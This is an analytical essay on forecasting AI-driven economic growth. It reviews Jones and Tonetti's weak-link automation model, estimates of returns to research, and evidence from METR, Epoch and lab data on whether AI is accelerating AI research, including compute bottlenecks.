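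When firms compete, each group of tasks makes up the same fraction of the sum as it does of total costs. Suppose machines begin to supply unlimited amounts of a group whose share of costs is s. That group's part of the sum falls to zero, 1−s of the sum remains, and output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave the example that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. That result assumes an elasticity of one half, at which the percentage gain roughly equals the share of costs. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 0.9%. The table shows the formula's results for larger shares.

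| Work that machines do without limit | Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005× | 1.009× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Cognitive work, lower estimate | 33% | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Cognitive work, higher estimate | 50% | 1.19× | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1× | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Jones and Tonetti's draft uses the lower estimate of the elasticity for cognitive work. The version of Jones's essay published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026 apparently uses the higher one, 0.2. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of all inputs, would raise output by 19%, which matches that elasticity. The choice of elasticity makes little difference when only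 software is automated, but a very large difference when machines do most of the work.

The formula also leaves out the gain from displaced cognitive workers moving to other tasks, because it holds the inputs to those tasks fixed. Suppose cognitive workers, physical workers and owners of capital each receive a third of income, and the elasticity is 0.3. Output would rise by 48% if all the displaced cognitive workers moved to physical work and did it as well as anyone, compared with 19% if they stopped working.

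Good evidence shows that the elasticity is below one, but there is less evidence for its exact value. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates for capital and labor, with a preferred value of 0.3, and newer studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms facing higher wages also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that other calibrated models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

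The history of computing supports the idea of weak links more directly. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share would have risen.

### What automation contributed to past growth

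A firm gains little on the day it replaces people with a machine, because it switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and people hardly do. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting,

productivity growth = baseline growth + k × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity growth here means growth in output that doesn't come from adding capital or labor. Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else except automation. The variable k is capital's share of income.

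Government statistics cover output and income for private business from 1950 to 2023, and for several industries over shorter periods, but none show when firms automated each task. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them, to list at least 100 necessary tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

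The accounting also assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. This is plausible, since work that people find slow and difficult, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. Under these assumptions, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital earning 35% of income, this faster improvement accounts for practically all of the 1.2% yearly productivity growth.

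Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never used them for new tasks. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would now be close to zero, instead of 42%. In their calculations for individual industries, which froze automation in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% of productivity growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

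The 87% figure depends on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined without automation. The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks, an approach Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement." If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the accounting would no longer show that automation drove most of past growth.

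### The simulations

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research adds to a single stock of ideas, and those ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output again. In one version, machines keep improving at their pace in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve at the pace of the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

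The strength of the loop is a number they call Φ (phi). As with the sum that Davidson and colleagues calculate, growth can accelerate without limit if it exceeds one:

Φ = r × (θ_people + θ_machines × k/(1−k))

Here r is the returns to research, which they set at one third, and each θ (theta) is the percentage improvement that 1% more ideas brings. Capital's long-run share of income, k, is 0.36, so k/(1−k) is 0.57. The two versions give

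- **past patterns:** Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) ≈ 0.95
- **computer industry:** Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) ≈ 2.06

If past patterns continue, growth in income per person reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. With Φ so close to one, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but sinks toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if people keep their 3%.

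In the computer-industry version, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people. Jones's May talk includes a faster version called "Moore's Law Everywhere," named after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

| | Computer industry, March 2026 | Moore's Law Everywhere, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
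| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2050, compared with the 2% trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

Jones gives no date for infinite income in the newer version. Extending its growth path suggests that growth would pass 30% in the late 2040s and income would become infinite in the mid-2050s. Both versions start in 2020 with growth more than twice the real trend, so they describe an economy in which machines everywhere had already started to improve like computers. Their dates are safer to read as waits of about 40 and 35 years from whenever that improvement starts than as calendar dates.

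Some results have changed considerably between drafts. When Jones and Tonetti (2026) presented *Past Automation and Future AI* in January, they used an elasticity of 0.5. Φ was 1.40 for past patterns, so growth would eventually have exploded, and incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend. They later lowered the elasticity to 0.3, which brought Φ below one. The timing changed less. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February seminar, Balsinde reports that weak links delay explosive growth by about 75 years, and growth stays low for that long in the March draft too.

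### Jones's expectations and two forecasts from 2024

Jones is less confident about slow growth than the simulations might suggest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* treats both a drastic acceleration and "business as usual" as possible. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes its warning that its perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions." Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Faster forecasts differ mainly in expecting the changes to take five years rather than 30.

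Computers show why the interval could last 30 years. They can invert a matrix almost instantly, but as Jones observes, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Radiologists are also more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. They do more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

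Some economists expected much less from AI over the following decade. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or under 1% after ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how he combined evidence on which tasks AI could affect with estimates of the cost savings. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year and questioned some of his data choices. Jones and Tonetti report Aghion and Bunel's figure as 0.7 points a year, which would add about 7% over a decade.

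The two forecasts differ at least sevenfold, so the results depend heavily on the estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves. Both forecasts cover the effects of generative AI in its first decade of use, not the interval between human-level AI and explosive growth. AI able to do every task would affect a far larger share of costs.

### The dispute over how fast automation spreads

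Jones and Tonetti's equations show how quickly firms would have to automate for growth to become explosive. While labor's share of income is stable, automation raises growth in income per person by

x/(1−σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. At the historical 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, this comes to 2.4 points. For total output to grow 30% a year, x would have to be about 20%, or twelve times the historical rate. At that pace, people's share of the tasks would fall from 19% to 5% in under seven years. At the historical pace it would take almost 80.

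Lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the required rate only from 14% to 23%, so most of the disagreement over dates is about whether AI could raise x to that level. This result is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' model, in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

In July 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor argued that AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires by about 2030, and that output will grow at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI. The blogger also argues that AI systems used to be built for a single task, but can now apply what they learn in one task to another. If so, the slow automation of the past is weak evidence of how fast future automation will be.

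The objection is strong for cognitive work. Its main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures mostly on software tasks. Extending the objection to physical work depends on a forecast that ordinary engineering will soon produce capable robots. Jones and Tonetti say that rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night may need people for several decades, and results from software tests don't refute that.

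Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the related complaint that there is "nothing particularly 'AI' about the model." The model has one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else. It also can't represent companies aiming their research at the tasks that hold output back, where an advance would pay best. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI.

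Jones and Tonetti have good answers to parts of this objection. Companies had strong reasons to work on bottlenecks in the past too, so the historical rate of automation already reflects that work. Digital workers also fit into the model, which treats any new way of doing a task without people as a better machine. But the model assumes a fixed pattern, taken from data for 1950 to 2023, for how much harder each further task is to automate. AI that learned many different tasks at once would change that pattern.

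Coey adds that AI might make research more productive by helping scientists to combine earlier work and to choose better experiments. Suppose that this raised r from one third to one half. Φ for past patterns would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, enough for growth to explode eventually. A rough formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives the wait as

1/((Φ − 1) × g)

where g is growth at the start. At 2% growth, the wait would be about 116 years, and the formula may well be too optimistic, since it gives 23 years for the computer-industry version and the full simulation takes 40. Higher returns of this size would therefore change whether growth explodes without bringing the date very close.

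The computer-industry version is a weaker answer to the critics than it first appears. Jones and Tonetti regard it as the fast extreme and think the real transition is likely to fall between their two versions. But firms in this version start by automating only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, the rate at which the computer industry automated its own work. Although automation then speeds up, the industry's history sets no upper limit on how fast a more general technology could spread. Jones and Tonetti can reply that electricity and computers were also general technologies and took decades to spread. That is a reason to doubt a transition of a few years, though neither could take over whole jobs as human-level AI could.

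Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Davidson and colleagues have built one of the missing pieces, separate feedback loops for software, hardware and general research. But their simulations impose a sudden rise in automation, so they don't show how fast automation would spread either.

### If AI can take over every task at once

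Once firms adopt human-level AI, human labor is no longer a weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output then becomes proportional to the stock of machines. Investment can multiply those machines and research can improve them, so growth explodes. Most of the decades in their simulations therefore come before human-level AI, while machines slowly become good enough to take over the remaining tasks. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 can accept their weak-link formula and still expect explosive growth to follow soon after.

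The interval could still be long if AI at first costs as much as the people it replaces. On the figures used earlier, machine workers would then have to become about eleven times cheaper before growth reached 30%. That would take nearly 60 years if machines improved by 4.1% a year, as in the past-patterns version, and 24 years if they improved by 10% a year, as in the computer-industry version. The wait would be shorter in the full model, where rising output also speeds up research. It would also be shorter if AI could do cognitive work for a small fraction of a salary from the start, or if computing hardware kept halving in price every 2.5 years.

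If people kept some tasks forever, this would limit how far output could rise but not how quickly, so growth could still be very fast for a while. With unlimited machine output for 95% of the economy and an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises 3.6-fold. Growth would average about 29% a year if that rise took five years, and less than 3% if it took 50. Actual growth would be slower than the five-year figure because no economy could build unlimited machines in that time.

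Other weak links would remain after human labor stopped being a weak link. Bayesian Investor claims the elasticity "ceases to matter" at that point, but also expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The elasticity would then matter again, because it would determine how much an energy shortage reduced the value of everything else. Jones and Tonetti's model contains only labor and a general kind of capital that investment can always expand, so it gives no estimate of how long a shortage of energy or minerals would hold back growth.

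## Whether returns to research are high enough

The forecasts described so far differ first on how much progress extra research effort brings. When AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if the returns to research, r, are above one and slows if they are below one. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues sets r for software at about one, so a modest error in the estimate could change the outcome.

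### Dividing one growth rate by another

Economists usually estimate r as a ratio:

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

In the ideas equation, steady growth in research effort eventually makes technology grow r times as fast as the effort, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of r. The estimate is less reliable when progress isn't steady. If technology growth is speeding up, the ratio understates r, because the extra effort hasn't yet had its full effect.

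Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known data in 2020. Their r is 5 for chips and 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, where research effort had to grow about three times as fast as technology. For software, a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reports 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other programs. Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research in 2025, and GovAI puts their central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

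| Technology | r | Cumulative research effort needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32 | 8.7 times as much |
| Stockfish | 0.825 | 2.3 times |
| Other software | About 1.3 | 1.7 times |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.8 to 1.4 times |
| Chips | 5 | 1.15 times |

Automated software research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice the effort of the one before. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, AI research would meet this condition, but research on the chess engine Stockfish would not.

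The AI figures are more relevant, but the chess figure is more reliably measured, because researchers can measure a chess program's strength by playing it against earlier versions. All the estimates describe research done by people, so applying them to automated research assumes the same pattern would continue.

### Measuring progress and effort in AI

Researchers usually measure AI software progress by how much less computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The rate varies greatly by field. Forethought reports that training an image-recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in translation, every four months in the game of Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though these figures cover shorter periods. For language models, the estimated doubling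 time is eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort tripled each year, that interval alone would imply an r anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance also leaves out some of the progress. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation and giving it a simple interface, and nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency that was equivalent to. Leaving out such gains makes r look lower than it is.

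The growth of training runs can cause an error in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold in small models. Some of the better algorithms, then, are better only with a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might not get those gains, and an r estimated while training runs were growing fast would be too high. A reasonable reply is that researchers looked for algorithms that suited large runs because companies had more chips every year, and that with fixed chips they would look for other kinds.

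Research effort is no easier to measure. It consists of human researchers, computing for experiments and, increasingly, computing for AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Suppose that salaries take a third of the budget and staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, while experiments take the rest and their computing grows 3.3-fold. Effort then grows by

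2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3

or threefold a year. Counting only the staff would raise the estimate of r by a fifth.

No data exist on how much AI companies spend on AI that does research, although this spending may now matter a good deal. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that work made up 5% of research spending, it would have multiplied total effort by 100^0.05, an increase of about 26% in half a year. An estimate of r that left out this increase would be too high.

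### The 15% threshold

Even a good estimate of r doesn't show whether the feedback loop sustains itself today, because people still do much of the research. That also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's best model went from 147 points in April 2025 to just under 159 in March 2026, so a point is worth roughly a month of recent progress. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

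r × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per point) > 1

The 6.5 comes from how scores rise with training compute, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set r at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The gain per point then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, compounded continuously, 4.5 points double research effort, which doubles efficiency again.

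For the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start, since the studies of that time were inconclusive. For the end they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast. The gain per point is

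ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. An average of 15% would have required an elevenfold speed-up over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also covers only human work, which is one part of research. If experiments matter as much as labor, quadrupling labor with the same computing power only doubles research effort, and the gain per point drops to about 4%.

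Research spending provides a separate check on the gain per point. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, that gain equals AI's share of research spending multiplied by the value of a point, measured in extra copies of the AI. Older studies imply that a point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the threshold, AI would have to account for half of all research spending if a point is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15%. Even a 9% gain would require a share of 29% to 58%, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI is probably still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments. The older studies may understate what a point is worth to today's agents, but for now this check also suggests that 9% is too high.

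But the gain per point is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides such a trend. If the gain had climbed evenly from zero to 17% a point, the average would still be about 9%, and the latest models would already be above the threshold. So the calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

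The threshold changes with r. In the next table, research effort grows threefold a year throughout and only the pace of algorithmic progress varies, based on estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
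| 3-fold | Pretraining, the value they use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% is enough. Epoch AI thinks improvement could be tenfold a year or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The finding that the loop was too weak in September 2026 depends on this uncertain rate of improvement as much as on the survey of engineers.

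### What the speed-up at Anthropic implies

The most direct evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

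According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that growth in training compute didn't speed up enough to explain the recent acceleration. Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A change of method can also raise test scores for a while without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of ability, around the time when companies introduced reasoning models, increased reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

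If AI did cause most of the doubling at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra works backward in three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing for training. If each normally supplies half, and the growth of computing stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
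2. Better algorithms come from both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and computing for experiments grows no faster, labor has to rise by the square of that number, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which is close to this guess. Their report also allows a rough update of the 9% figure. The April 2026 survey gave a fourfold speed-up, so the reported speed-up tripled in about seven months. If the models gained one or two points a month, they gained seven to 14 points in that time, and each point added between 8% and 16% to the speed-up. Allowing for experiments cuts that gain to between 4% and 8% per point. The two surveys may not be comparable. On these numbers, the loop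 reaches the threshold only if r is well above one or research depends almost entirely on labor.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links. Models with better index scores gave Anthropic much more research labor than Davidson had expected, so the first link is considerably stronger. On the second, more labor evidently helped even without faster growth in training computing, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless. A shortage of computing could still stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third link, from research effort to better models, looks slightly stronger because some of the progress came more easily than expected. Davidson concludes that the evidence favors acceleration but "could still go either way."

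Someone who doubts that AI made Anthropic's researchers much faster still has to explain the doubled pace. Unless hiring or computing for experiments also sped up, the remaining explanation is that each unit of research effort now yields more progress, which means a higher r.

Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. This is the share of the work that AI carries out, which is a different quantity. In the simple task model, if AI did 26% of the tasks at negligible cost, research labor would be multiplied by only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. A tenfold increase would require AI to do 90% of the tasks. The estimates are compatible only if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, which is plausible at a company where AI wrote over 80% of the approved code by May.

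The share of projects that Claude leads could also rise because a company spends more to run more copies, even if each result costs more than a person's would. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding by AI shows how quickly such spending can grow. The rapid rise in Claude's share is strong evidence that AI can now carry out research tasks by itself, but it is little help in estimating how much further progress each improvement will bring.

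There is some evidence that AI labor runs into diminishing returns sooner than human labor. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent results come from a single run on one narrow problem, so they don't show how newer models would do across a whole research program.

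### The fall in pretraining loss

Tests of ability depend on which tasks the testers choose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues for a simpler measure, how well a model predicts text before any further training. Pachocki regards this ability as the source of the intelligence that other training methods put to use. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss.

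OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

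This striking change may owe little to AI doing research. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. The break in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together.

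A stall followed by a catch-up would exaggerate the acceleration, because the stall makes the earlier trend look slow. On Cotra and Denain's two lines, loss fell by an average of about 0.046 a year from GPT-3.5 to November 2026. The recent pace is a little over three times that average, which is still fast but much less than seven times. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the stored research and spare computing, whereas a self-sustaining feedback loop would make loss fall faster and faster.

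Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which loss doesn't capture. Changes in how models split text into pieces may also distort the comparison, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

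The Epoch index shows no matching break, which is another reason for caution. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. A model that predicts each word better may gain less from reasoning at length, so its overall ability may not rise as fast as its loss falls. The strength of the loop depends on how much more research the better model can do, which loss alone doesn't measure.

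Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Both companies would also have to disclose how much computing each model took to train before anyone could separate a stronger feedback loop from heavier spending, because efficiency is the part of the improvement that computing doesn't explain.

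### Laboratory data that would settle it

AI companies could narrow the range for r by publishing how much computing went into their models since 2024 and how their research budgets divide among staff, experiments and AI labor. Outsiders could then calculate how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing, instead of assuming that each triples every year. Separate figures for small and large models would show how much of the progress depends on ever larger training runs.

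The gain in research effort per index point is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing so with a randomized trial. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing power for experiments. If the models were five points apart, a gain of 15% per point would make the first group about 2.1 times as productive, and a gain of 9% about 1.6 times. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain was rising. It would be difficult to judge the value of the research as well as its quantity, since AI that produces many small improvements may look more productive than it is.

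A company could also vary how many researchers and how much computing it gives different teams, to learn how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice as much of both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, labor is the main constraint and AI can relieve it.

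Companies already have much of this information. Anthropic told METR that it redacted confidential details that could help competitors advance faster. GovAI's proposal would avoid part of that problem by having companies report to governments and outside auditors in a standard form. The reports would include how companies divide their research spending and what fraction of research contributions comes from AI.

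## Whether bottlenecks bind before they are automated

High returns to research can't keep progress accelerating if AI labor multiplies while something else that research needs stays scarce. Few people on either side deny that AI research has such bottlenecks, as the wider economy does. They disagree about whether the bottlenecks will slow progress before AI can automate them. As AI labor grows, the work that AI can't do becomes relatively scarcer, but AI also learns to do more of that work.

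### How fast automation has to advance

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the race with a formula for η (eta), the percentage by which effective labor, the combined work of people and AI, rises when AI labor rises by 1%:

η = 1/(1 + x^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

- **C/L** is the amount of AI labor per unit of human labor.
- **x** is the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, which is 1 when AI does half of them.
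- **θ (theta)** is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ in earlier sections.

When θ is one, η equals the automated share of tasks, which is why that share appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. When θ is below one, η falls as AI labor grows. If θ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks, η equals 1/(1 + C/L). The table shows η for this level of automation and two higher ones.

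| AI labor per unit of human labor | 50% of tasks automated | 91% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Nearly 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | Nearly 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

If AI labor starts equal to human labor and grows a hundredfold, automation has to rise from 50% to about 91% of tasks to keep η at 0.5. In the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, growth accelerates as long as η is above about 0.13 in every sector. If automation stayed at 50% of tasks, η would fall below that level once AI labor reached 6.5 times human labor. AI labor that grew tenfold a year would reach that point in about ten months.

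In general, η doesn't fall as long as

rate at which x shrinks ≥ (1−θ) × growth rate of C/L

If AI labor per person grows tenfold a year and the elasticity θ is 0.5, then x, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, has to shrink by a factor of about 3.2 every year. If half of tasks are automated at the start, that share would need to reach 91% after two years and 99% after four. If θ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, x would have to shrink fivefold a year.

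If there is even one task that AI can never do, this condition eventually fails, because x then has a floor while C/L keeps rising, which pushes η toward zero. But that may be a long way off. If people keep 1% of the tasks forever and θ is 0.5, η is still 0.5 when there is 9,800 times as much AI labor as human labor and effective labor is about 5,000 times what people could supply by themselves. A permanent bottleneck that small rules out endless acceleration but allows explosive growth first.

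Within AI research, automation seems to be outpacing the bottlenecks for now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the human-only share of research tasks has to shrink by about 30% a year to keep η from falling, and that software progress alone shrinks it by about 69% a year. But automation falls behind in a fifth of the paper's simulations, and the simulations leave out computing for experiments and training, which more AI researchers can't directly replace.

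### Computing for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models. If a company has a million AI researchers but no more chips, many of them may have to wait for a chance to test anything. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software explosion once AI can fully replace human researchers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research computing and labor. In the notation of the ideas equation, software progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates under these conditions:

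| Elasticity between computing and labor | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | λ × (weight of labor in research) > β |
| Below one | β < 0 |

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. If a company shifts strongly toward computing when it gets cheaper relative to wages, computing must be a good substitute for researchers. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, far above the threshold. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest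 models, so what matters is how many such experiments a company can afford. That version gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of a given amount of computing fell steeply relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labor's share of research spending fell over the same period. This shift in spending suggests that labor and the other input are substitutes if that input is computing, which got cheaper, but complements if it is near-frontier experiments, which got more expensive.

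If the simple version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate. The estimate changed enormously, which favors the pessimistic version. But the pessimistic version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. The pessimistic version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio drifted over the decade, though a constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems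 fair.

Even an elasticity below one can allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The table extends the calculation to other elasticities, giving computing and labor equal weight.

| Elasticity | Largest speed-up from unlimited AI labor on fixed chips |
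|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
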